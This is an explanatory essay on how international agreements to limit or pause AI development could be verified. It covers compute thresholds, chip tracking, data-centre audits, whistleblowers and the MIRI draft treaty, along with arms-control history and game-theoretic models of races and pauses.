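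Inspectors could instead make large training runs impractical by slowing communication between chips. Chips training a model constantly send each other large updates, while chips running a chatbot mostly send out short pieces of text. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, proposed letting chips communicate quickly within groups of, say, 128 but very slowly with anything outside. They thought this would need only minor changes to existing equipment and no access to anyone's code. A single group of 128 H100s could still do about 4 × 10^23 operations in 90 days, so the method suits a high limit on training compute better than a low one. Training methods that need less communication would also weaken it.

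A third approach is to require data centre owners to account for how their chips are used. The owner logs every job, inspectors rerun some of the jobs to check the log, and power meters help them estimate how much work the chips did in total. Inspectors then assess whether the work the log doesn't explain is large enough to hide a banned run.

A site with 40,000 H100s has 3.6 million chip-days available over 90 days. The 10^26 run would use about 2.9 million of them. If the owner can account for 80 per cent of the chip-days, the remaining 720,000 are far too few for a hidden run of that size. But a run of 10^24 operations takes only about 29,000 chip-days, so a ban at that level would require the owner to account for more than 99 per cent. Equipment failures and imprecise power meters could easily leave more than 1 per cent unaccounted for.

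If inspectors rerun a training job, a mismatch alone proves nothing, because two honest runs can produce slightly different numbers, as *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) explains. *OVIG* (2026) allows small differences, up to a limit set by experiment. *Trusting What You Cannot See* reduces the work by repeating only small parts of the training inside protected hardware. Both methods are meant for customers checking a company they have hired. A government could go to greater lengths and write code and data designed to pass the check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists tests that would catch this as an unsolved problem, along with building a small computing cluster that both sides trust to repeat the work.

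Inspectors also need to know that the owner hasn't changed the log. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. It calculates fingerprints of all the data that passes through and sends only those to the inspectors. The inspectors can later ask for some of the original data, which a secure facility checks without showing it to them. If the owner had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one of the misreported records, however much data the site handled.

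The design doesn't require the rivals to trust the same processor. A splitter in the optical cable lets the owner see exactly what the inspectors receive, but not alter it. The device also replaces the parts of each message where someone could hide a code, using random numbers that both sides help to choose. It can't stop secret training inside the building, but it makes the finished model hard to get out. It works only if inspectors make sure there are no other cables or transmitters. Cankaya and colleagues have published a specification and expect that a few engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

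### Mechanisms built into chips

Chips could record their own operations. H100s already count the operations they perform, but engineers added these counters to find faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's own software. Ansari therefore considers them suitable for cooperative companies but weak against a determined cheat.

Stronger designs would make the chip enforce the limit. In one, thousands of circuits spread across the chip each hold an allowance that shrinks as the chip works, and the chip stops when the allowance runs out. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. Another design seals a separate processor in a case with the AI chip to monitor everything that goes in or out. This design is easier to protect, but the whole check fails if someone breaks into that processor.

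Neither mechanism will be ready soon. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them, then four more years for enough of the new chips to come into use. On that estimate, an agreement signed at the end of 2026 couldn't rely on them until sometime between 2032 and 2034. Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful about one version of the sealed processor. They thought engineers could design and test it in under two years and then add it to existing chips.

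Both governments would also have to trust the chip itself, as they would in a confidential test of a model. Baker and colleagues suggest using open chip designs and checking scans of finished chips against them, but the comparison method still needs research. Ansari argues that the chips don't need to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find. The IAEA applies a similar standard to its seals and cameras.

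### Interviews and whistleblowers

Every large project involves people who know about it. Inspectors can interview engineers and compare their accounts, and governments can protect and reward people who report violations. Baker and colleagues consider these methods relatively simple, and they consider whistleblower programmes in particular ready to use. Unlike a satellite, a whistleblower could reveal a small site or a banned experiment at a declared site.

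Inspectors are more likely to learn about a hidden site from its staff if many people work there. Suppose each person independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting the site. The chance that at least one does is 87 per cent with 200 people and 18 per cent with 20. A government can make reports less likely by choosing loyal staff, isolating them and threatening their families, and some people are good at lying in interviews.

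The US Senate passed a bill in May 2026 that would pay people who report chip smuggling 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines and protect them from dismissal, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Such a law might persuade an employee of a trading company in Singapore to report smuggling. It offers much less to a Chinese engineer on a state project or an American on a classified one, either of whom might go to prison for talking to foreign inspectors.

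Each side can also spy, which doesn't require the other's permission. But spies can't easily show their evidence to third parties without exposing how they got it, so accusations based on spying are harder to prove.

Baker and colleagues think that several independent methods could give governments confidence, because anyone cheating would have to evade all of them. They expect that a determined state could evade most of the technical methods today, so an inspectorate set up now would rely mainly on visits, cameras, interviews and intelligence.

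### The MIRI proposal

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that uses nearly all these checks. MIRI, a non-profit in Berkeley, expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if companies build it with present methods. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

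The treaty would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and those below 10^22 would be unrestricted. Some public models already exceed the upper limit. DeepSeek's R1, for example, took about four times as many operations to train. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and because better algorithms will make the same amount of training produce more capable systems.

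Satellites would be almost useless as the main check on such a low limit, because a hidden site with 10,000 H100s could reach 10^24 operations in under three days. The treaty therefore depends on finding the chips. No one could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies and police would help find existing chips, and inspectors would at first have constant physical access to the chips in monitored facilities.

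The most controversial part of the treaty is its ban on research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. Scher and colleagues point out that better algorithms have cut the operations needed for a given capability to a third each year. If the treaty limited only chips, inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller clusters and eventually home computers, which Scher and colleagues don't think anyone should do. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, few enough to monitor through interviews and whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check approved training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would suggest that someone had been doing banned research.

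Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their treaty the world would give up useful AI systems, the United States would lose its lead, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Inspections might leak secrets, and a government could misuse the power to track chips and researchers. The chips would still exist, so a country that openly broke the treaty could start training quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might delay such a country by a decade or more, but Scher and colleagues chose the milder plan so that people could keep using today's AI.

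They accept these costs because they think that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is intolerable and that racing carries at least that risk. Someone who thinks the danger is much smaller, or that a few years of extra safety work would deal with it, has little reason to accept a halt this broad. Scher and colleagues also admit that neither government is currently willing to sign, and propose starting with smaller steps to build confidence.

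### What counting chips misses

Scher and colleagues believe their treaty would work technically if governments adopted it now, but warn that changes in how companies develop AI could undermine it. Barnett and Scher (2025) similarly argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that rivals can see each other's projects today largely because leading models need so many chips, but that this could change.

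A single discovery could seriously weaken an agreement. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2. Another discovery of that size would reduce the 32,000 chips in the 90-day example to about 4,500, and inspectors might not hear about it until somebody had used it.

A developer can also improve a model it already has. Further training takes far fewer operations than training a model from scratch, so the MIRI treaty sets a stricter limit for it, 10^23 operations. Sixteen H100s, the most that anyone could keep without monitoring, would pass that limit in about six months. Models also often do better when they have more time to work on each question, which requires no further training and would look like ordinary use to an inspector.

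A developer could also escape monitoring by splitting a training run across many small sites. A hundred groups of 16 chips, each too small to be monitored, would reach 10^24 operations in 18 days if they could work together over the internet without losing speed. Slow connections make this much less efficient in practice, but researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication. This is partly why Scher and Thiergart preferred tracking chips to searching for data centres.

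Research done by AI may be the hardest case for inspectors. A company could ask an existing model to look for better algorithms, and inspectors would see chips running a finished model, which the treaty permits. Interviews would also reveal less if a few people directed work that once needed hundreds. Scher and colleagues want to halt development before AI can automate much of this research, because controlling how people use a model would take more invasive checks than controlling training. Inspectors would have to look at what users ask the model to do.

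## Why might governments refuse inspections that would work?

Few governments would let a rival's inspectors read the questions their officials and engineers ask an AI model, even if none of those questions broke an agreement. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) think that such reluctance is the main obstacle to limiting weapons. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, roughly 2.2 per cent of its output. Rivals could often keep the same balance of power for less money if both held back, so this spending is as puzzling as war. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Inspections can remove that fear, so Coe and Vaynman ask why states so seldom allow them.

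### Too little inspection or too much

In the model, B could build new weapons and A could monitor B. If they make a deal, they avoid the waste of an arms race or a war, and A can reward B with part of what they save. Suppose the saving is worth 1. A secret attempt to arm costs B 0.05 and has a one in ten chance of succeeding, and success would leave B better off by 6 than if the deal collapsed. The attempt is worth 0.1 × 6 − 0.05 = 0.55 to B, not counting the reward it might lose.

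B loses the reward if the attempt succeeds, because A then sees the new weapons. B also loses the reward if inspectors detect a failed attempt. If they detect a failed attempt with probability τ, B's chance of losing the reward is 0.1 + 0.9τ. Even if A hands over the whole saving, B will keep the deal only if this chance is at least 0.55, so τ must be at least one half. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement.

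Governments' need for security limits how much they can let inspectors learn. Inspectors who visit a base to look for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. B can always expel them and arm openly, which is worth the same 0.55, so the deal has to give B at least that much and leaves at most 0.45 for A. If the inspectors' knowledge would add more than 0.45 to what A could get from a war, A would rather fight than keep the deal. B expects this and keeps the inspectors out.

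Whether any level of inspection meets both requirements depends on how quickly secrets leak as detection improves. Suppose each 10 percentage points of detection gives A an advantage worth 0.05 in a war, at B's expense. The deal then works at any detection rate between about 53 and 90 per cent. The lower limit rises slightly with leakage because new weapons are worth more to a side that inspection has weakened. If each 10 points instead gives A an advantage of 0.1, inspectors need a detection rate of about 56 per cent, but B is safe only up to 45 per cent. No rate meets both requirements, so the transparency–security trade-off prevents a deal that would benefit both sides.

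If inspections leaked nothing, a deal would always be possible in the model, even if B could arm quickly and A could respond only slowly. Refusal therefore comes from a commitment problem. A can't commit to not using what its inspectors learn against B, so B refuses to admit them, and A never gets the information that would have reassured it.

The model also assumes that A acts on every violation it detects. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, says that the US government is typically "loath to call out and seriously act upon" cheating because it wants to protect the negotiations. In the first example, if A acted on only half of the violations its inspectors detected, they would have to detect every violation.

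### The inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors tried to confirm that Iraq had given up nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the inspectors, and in 2003 the United States invaded, largely to end the programmes.

Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors because their visits would also have exposed how Saddam Hussein was protected. His palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. The United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed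 were to sites tied to his security. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that if the inspections had leaked nothing useful to his enemies, Saddam would have let the inspectors go anywhere, and there would have been no war. Their evidence doesn't fully support this, because they also report that Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, and permanent inspections would have prevented that however little they leaked.

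They also study the great powers between the world wars and the superpowers in the Cold War. Together, the arms races in their three cases make up almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That figure shows how large the races were, but not how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

### When the secret is weakness

Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections because they would have revealed how weak it was. The British Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was tolerable only as long as other countries didn't know. Britain had also promised to defend France against a German attack, and inspections might have convinced the French that this promise was worthless. But France would accept limits on armies and air forces only if inspectors could confirm that Germany stayed inferior. The great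 powers did agree to limit large warships, but those treaties needed no inspectors because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, where spies could watch.

Britain's fear applies directly to an inspection meant to show who leads in AI. While an inspector checking a missile limit can report only whether a country has kept to it, one comparing two countries' AI has to report how strong each is, and the weaker side wants to hide that.

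Suppose the laggard would win a contest with probability 0.3, but its rival believes the probability is 0.5, and a contest would leave each side worse off by the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize. The rival would offer the laggard 0.4 of the prize to avoid a contest, but only 0.2 after an accurate inspection. The laggard would lose half of its share even if the inspectors never saw a line of code. A sealed computer that outputs only a score can't prevent this, because the score would reveal the laggard's weakness.

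The leading country has less reason than its rival to worry about inspectors revealing how capable its AI is, but more reason to worry about them exposing its methods, which the rival could copy. President Trump argued from the leader's position when he refused to open up to China. A leader that wants recognition can also publish its results without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman assume that states have already revealed whatever it helps them to reveal, so inspectors would find only secrets that hurt the state if disclosed.

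A refusal is hard to interpret. Britain refused because it was weak, while American officials thought Iraq refused because it was secretly strong. If China turned inspectors away, Americans couldn't tell whether it was hiding a strong model, a weak one or the location of its chips.

Checking a pause agreement reveals less than comparing rivals' models, because inspectors need to know only whether anyone is training a more capable model, not how good the existing ones are. But they would still count chips and examine how data centres use them, which would tell each side a good deal about the other's resources.

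### The dead zone

Inspections expose more secrets in some fields than in others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, trace this to two properties of a technology. The first is distinguishability, which is how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian use. Battleships are easy to tell from cargo ships, but many military drones look the same as civilian ones. When the two uses look alike, inspectors have to examine the technology more closely.

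The second property is integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Long-range rockets do little except launch satellites and warheads, so inspectors who examine them learn little about anything else. Inspectors at a shipyard may learn about many kinds of military and commercial vessel. Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 weapon technologies by these properties and compared the technologies' arms-control records.

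| | Narrow use | Use across the forces and the economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles: technology creates few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with national intelligence or limited access |
| **Military use hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intensive inspection | Drones, cyber weapons and space weapons: almost no agreements |

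Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone", and their essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues places AI there. The same model can plan deliveries for a shop or supplies for an army. Inspectors would need access to code and internal systems to find out which it was doing, and that access could expose both military plans and trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the IAEA. Governments could tolerate IAEA inspectors in nuclear power plants because inspectors there learned little about their armed forces.

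AI may also push other weapons into the dead zone. Outsiders can recognise a warship partly by the space it needs for its crew, so a crewless cargo ship that carried missiles could look like any other cargo ship.

### A cartel to mark military AI

Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would keep military AI visibly different from civilian AI, rather than limit AI. Members might have to put a verifiable watermark in every military system, run it on special chips or isolated networks, and make its decisions easier for people to follow. Auditors would check that these features were present and working. Countries outside the cartel would have to adopt the same standards to obtain military AI or security guarantees from its members.

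Rockets are a precedent for two uses of a technology becoming easy to tell apart. In the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and satellite launchers in much the same way. By the 1970s, the missiles were in remote underground silos, where they could better survive an attack, while satellite launchers stayed above ground. Neither government made this change to help inspectors.

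Companies might join because governments buy a lot of AI and could exclude those that stayed out. American chemical companies supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. Cold War history also gives the idea some support. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) argues that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance, so bitter rivals can sometimes collude.

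The main weakness of watermarks is that a state hiding a weapon would not mark it. To find unmarked weapons, auditors would have to look inside systems their owners called civilian, which is the problem the cartel is supposed to avoid.

Vaynman and Volpe also set demanding conditions for their cartel. Any secret advantage from cheating must be small and short-lived, the first country to build AGI must not gain a massive advantage, and the rules must not expose company secrets. In their essay in Kreps and colleagues, they assume that the major powers will reach each milestone at about the same time and that breakthroughs will be fairly public. The cartel could therefore help steady a close, gradual competition. It would do little for rivals who fear that a short lead could be decisive, and they couldn't learn from a watermark who was ahead.

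### Is superintelligence a separate project?

*The Manhattan Trap* accepts that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but argues that a project to build superintelligence would lie outside the dead zone. Such a project would need the largest data centres, which outsiders can recognise. It would not be integrated into the economy, because nobody can depend on a system that doesn't exist yet. A government could protect most of its secrets by keeping the computers that train the system apart from those that run military AI. Because a race could be so dangerous, governments should be willing to let some secrets out to prevent one.

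Inspections don't have to be perfect, according to the paper. Suppose each side gets 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. A side that thinks its rival will hold back with probability p expects 10p from holding back and 1 + p from racing, so it should hold back whenever p is above about 11 per cent. But if racing alone gave it 12 instead of 2, it would race whatever it believed about its rival.

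A government's willingness to accept inspections depends on how attractive it finds winning alone. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a lone winner might lose control of its AI system, provoke an attack or destroy its own democracy. A government confident of avoiding all three would be less willing to accept imperfect inspections, or to give up secrets for them.

The two kinds of project are also hard to separate, because companies now sell the models that their largest training runs produce. Inspectors could easily tell such a run from the training of a small medical model, but they couldn't tell whether it was meant to produce superintelligence or next year's commercial product.

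Governments could avoid distinguishing military from civilian uses by banning both. Coe and Vaynman note that the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, between the wars. Nobody would have had to distinguish an army's lorries from a farmer's, but the economy would have lost all of them. MIRI's draft treaty makes a similar trade by banning every training run above a certain size, whatever its purpose.

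*The Manhattan Trap* concedes that its argument would weaken if developers could spread training over many sites or manage with much smaller runs. Either change would make a banned project look more like ordinary computing. The paper also answers only part of Vaynman and Volpe's case, because it covers the training of the most powerful systems, while Vaynman and Volpe focus mainly on military uses of AI.

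### Missiles and germs

The United States and the Soviet Union solved a similar problem in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of land-based missiles. The missiles were on mobile launchers and could be hidden from satellites, so nobody could reliably check a ban without inspectors on the ground. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place. Soviet leaders refused, and American officials later realised they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar.

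Negotiators then settled on a narrower check. Inspectors would monitor one missile factory, with a sensor at the exit to show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted missiles also made there. Both sides knew that some cheating might escape the sensor but judged the deal still worth having. The Soviet leadership had also concluded that its generals were resisting inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence. AI companies might likewise call something a security risk when it would only embarrass them.

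By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly expanded its weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and other governments had no right to inspect the laboratory. Russia admitted to the programme in 1992. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft plan for inspections, saying it would put defence and business secrets at risk and still fail to catch cheats. In its view, the plan therefore met neither of Coe and Vaynman's requirements.

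A rule about how people use existing AI models would be about as hard to verify by inspection as the ban on biological weapons. Germs are microscopic, and laboratories may handle the same ones for medicine or for weapons. Similarly, people can easily copy a finished AI model and use the same model for peaceful or military work.

Rules about training have more in common with the INF Treaty. A few factories make the chips, the largest data centres are hard to hide, and inspectors can ask a narrow question. The device that Cankaya and colleagues propose for data-centre cables would work rather like the sensor at the missile factory, since it would give inspectors fingerprints of the data instead of the data itself. In the earlier example, this kind of check could halve what A learns from each 10 points of detection, from 0.1 to 0.05, and so make a deal possible. AI is harder to inspect than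 missiles were because nobody has yet built that device, and because better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a cheat would need, whereas the banned missiles stayed the same size.

Governments can also stop wanting inspections that work. New START, a 2010 treaty, let American and Russian inspectors visit each other's nuclear bases. It was due to expire in February 2021, but the two governments extended it for five years (CSBA, *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*). Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) accepts that technical problems such as espionage matter, but first examines why adversaries negotiate at all. *The Manhattan Trap* describes political will as a bigger barrier than technology.

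### What rivals could build together

The United States and China could work on inspection tools before either agreed to admit an inspector. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines four areas of safety research and finds that two of them, verification methods and shared protocols, may suit rivals particularly well.

Joint work between rivals might make AI more capable everywhere, help one rival catch up, expose secrets or give a partner the chance to do harm. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it safer but also more useful, so a rival that learned the method would gain in both ways. Tests of whether a model could help someone build a nuclear or biological weapon are difficult to share because they involve national secrets.

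Chinese scientists have been the most frequent foreign co-authors of American AI safety papers since 2017, although most such papers have no foreign author. Rival governments have shared safety technology too. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. An AI verification device might be much harder to explain safely if its design depended on details of the chips or models it monitored.

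A government may also fear that its partner could plant a hidden flaw in a device that both sides helped to build. The Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly unarmed surveillance planes over one another, dealt with a similar fear. The country being observed may inspect the plane and its sensors before the flight, or require the visitors to use a plane it provides.

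## When would a verified pause hold?

Suppose the United States and China agree to pause AI development and admit inspectors, even though the inspectors might learn secrets. Each government still has to decide whether to keep its word. That depends first on what it would do if it were certain its rival had stopped.

A government that would race even if its rival stopped is in a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is its best choice whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if both stopped. A government that would stop if it were sure its rival would too has a trust problem. Inspectors' reports can solve a trust problem on their own, but in a prisoner's dilemma they must also make a government expect to do worse by cheating than by complying.

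### Which game are the rivals playing?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose careful or accelerated development. One of them will reach AGI first, which is worth A to the winner and B to the other country. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to x. Acceleration by either country also makes a disaster more likely, which lowers each country's payoff by c.

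A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. On average it gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c, and have a trust problem if it is smaller.

Suppose being first is worth 10, being second is worth 2, and a careful country has a one-in-five chance of beating an accelerating rival. Accelerating alone then brings a gain of 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. The table shows what a country can expect when the disaster cost is below 2.4 and when it is above.

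| Disaster cost | Both careful | Accelerates alone | Careful alone | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (prisoner's dilemma) | 6 | 7.4 | 2.6 | 5 |
| 3 (trust problem) | 6 | 5.4 | 0.6 | 3 |

In both rows, a country that expects its rival to accelerate does better by accelerating too. The risk of disaster doesn't deter it, because in this model a second accelerating country adds no further danger. Abraham and colleagues list this among the assumptions that later work could change. Careful development also falls short of a pause, since someone still builds AGI.

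*The Manhattan Trap* argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust problem, because the race would endanger even the winner. In one of its examples, the United States is about to build superintelligence and believes it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. If inspections cut the 20 per cent to 5, the United States would hold back, even if it feared both outcomes as much as before.

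The example works because the United States wants only to survive, as *The Manhattan Trap* assumes states do. A government that also wanted lasting military superiority would value being first more. In the RAND formula, a decisive strategic advantage widens the gap between A and B, while the dangers of superintelligence raise c. The disagreement is about which effect is larger, and the game depends on the answer. Neither study measures these values.

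Some AI company leaders describe the race as a trust problem. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Amodei agreed but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. These statements are weak evidence that either company would pause, because a company that meant to keep racing could say the same thing.

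The game can also change as AGI gets closer. In a second version of the RAND model, development takes many rounds, and countries earn something from their AI in each round before AGI arrives. In the row with a disaster cost of 1, accelerating alone brings a net gain of 1.4. If AGI then has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, two careful countries stay careful as long as each earns at least 0.16 more per round than it would by accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 per cent, each has to earn at least 1.4 more per round. This fits Tan's expectation of a sprint near the end.

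Faster development would normally earn more in the meantime, so even 0.16 may be too much to expect. If AGI is still far off and each country credibly threatens to accelerate for good after the other's first breach, both can stay careful as long as they earn more when both are careful than when both accelerate. But the threat works only if each can detect the other's breach.

### Stopping without a treaty

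Fudenberg and Koh ask how far two companies would advance their technology if nobody could enforce an agreement between them. In their model, each company improves its technology at the same steady speed until it chooses to stop, after which it can't restart. A company's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either company is still advancing, a disaster may wipe out all future profits for both. Once both have stopped, the danger ends and they keep earning from the technology they have built.

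Each company therefore compares how fast further progress would raise its profits with how likely a disaster is. In one of the paper's examples, the danger starts at a rate of 0.2 a year, if we call the model's unit of time a year, and grows. Better technology raises profits at a rate of 0.3 a year, and taking customers from an equally advanced rival adds another 0.5. The companies therefore want to continue until the danger reaches 0.8 (a 55 per cent chance of disaster within a year), which takes about three and a half years. A company whose rival had never got started would have few customers left to win, so it would stop after about 1.9 years, when the danger was just over 0.4.

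If each company can see at once when the other stops, neither goes past three and a half years, even without a treaty or punishment. A company left racing alone at that point would rather stop, since further progress adds more danger than profit. Each company therefore knows that if it stops first, its rival will follow immediately, so it loses nothing by stopping.

The race is still dangerous. With these numbers, the chance of a disaster before the companies stop is 78 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for the company without a serious rival. Perfect observation keeps the companies from racing past the point where both want to stop, but competition has already moved that point much too far.

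### The wish to stop second

If a company stops and its rival learns of it late, the company falls further behind in the meantime and still faces the danger that the rival creates.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a more dangerous race. The danger has a constant rate of 1 a year, a company's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 0.5, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 0.25. Companies discount future profits at 10 per cent a year. If current profits are 1 a year, stopping together now is worth 10 to each company, racing forever is worth 1.18, and stopping alone is worth 0.74 if the rival never notices.

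If a company's rival would take more than 15 years on average to notice that it had stopped, both companies might race forever, because neither gains by stopping first. With a shorter delay, one of them eventually stops. At 15 years, the rival has only a one in 16 chance of noticing before disaster strikes, but that is just enough to make stopping first worthwhile, because a joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as racing.

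Even when news travels faster, each company would still rather stop second. With an average delay of one month, stopping first is worth about 9.1 to a company, while continuing until it learns that its rival has stopped is worth about 9.6. So each holds out for a while, and the technology advances past the point where both wanted to stop. When monitoring is fast enough, the average overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

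### How much trust does a stop need?

A company may also fear that its rival will never stop. Fudenberg and Koh call such a rival "crazy", though it might be a company or government that thinks the danger is small. Whether a rival would ever stop is private information about its intentions, and a test of its best model wouldn't reveal it.

With the numbers from the more dangerous race and an average delay of four years, there are three zones of trust:

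- **Low trust.** If each company thinks there is less than a 7 per cent chance that the other is willing to stop, both race forever.
- **Medium trust.** Between 7 and 30 per cent, they can stop together on an agreed date, but they might also race forever. Neither will stop first.
- **High trust.** Above 30 per cent, it pays to stop first if the rival seems likely to hold out for long. At 50 per cent, the chance that two willing companies race forever is at most 19 per cent.

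These thresholds are low because racing is so deadly in the example. With a delay of one year, no company stops unless it thinks there is at least an 11 per cent chance that its rival is willing to stop. If the danger were 0.6 a year instead of 1, the threshold would be 25 per cent.

When trust is high, faster detection helps. If the average delay in detection falls from four years to three months, the greatest possible chance that two willing companies race forever falls from 19 per cent to less than 0.5 per cent.

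When the companies trust each other less, faster detection can at first do harm. Suppose they have agreed on a date to stop, and each thinks there is about an 8 per cent chance that the other is willing to stop. Each could keep the agreement or carry on until it had proof that its rival had stopped. The table compares these choices. It also shows the value of stopping first when a willing rival will race until it notices that the other has stopped.

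| Average delay | Stop on the agreed date | Wait for proof | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 3 months | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.31 | 1.18 |

If proof that a rival has stopped takes four years to arrive, each company stops on the agreed date, because waiting for proof would mean years of danger. If proof takes one year, waiting becomes the better choice. But if both wait, neither stops, so no proof ever arrives and both race forever. If proof takes three months, waiting is even more attractive, but stopping first is now better than racing, so one company can stop and expect a willing rival to follow soon. Even then, the chance that two willing companies race forever could be as high as 56 per cent.

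At this level of trust, the agreed date stops working once the average detection delay falls below about 2.3 years. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about seven months. Cutting the delay from three years to one would therefore make matters worse, because the agreed date would no longer work and stopping first would not yet be worthwhile.

A treaty could require both sides to stop at the same moment in front of each other's inspectors, so that neither could gain by waiting for news. *The Manhattan Trap* suggests a promise to stop if the rival does, but expresses doubt that any promise between states could bind them when their survival is at stake.

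### A pause with a clock

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that stops can't restart, so the agreement is safe once both have stopped. A real pause would leave the chips, staff and models in place, so either side could secretly start again. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies how long such a pause could last.

Gan suggests using the model to test Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project. Under Plan A, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They would pause in 2035, when AI had reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each side would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and companies would train models only in audited clusters. Research would be transparent.

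In Gan's example, one country is six months behind the other. If the leader stopped and the follower kept going, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because much of its progress comes from copying the leader and there is less left to copy as the gap closes. Gan takes the lag and the catch-up time from judgements by the AI Futures Project. In the model, those two figures imply that copying accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's progress at the start, a share that nobody has measured.

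Both countries keep installing chips during the pause. In the model, computing power doubles every six months, which is enough to double the speed of research every year. A follower that breaks the pause in month 24 has the same capability as on the first day but four times the research capacity, so it catches up in 5.74 months instead of 12. The response window, the time the leader has to respond, shrinks by the same amount, even though the gap between the two countries' AI systems hasn't changed.

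Suppose inspectors are equally likely to uncover a secret programme in any month, at a rate of 0.2 per month, so that they need five months on average. Their chance of finding it within t months is 1 − e^(−0.2t), which is 91 per cent over 12 months but only 68 per cent over 5.74 months. They would have to work about twice as fast, at a rate of 0.42 per month, to restore the chance to 91 per cent by month 24.

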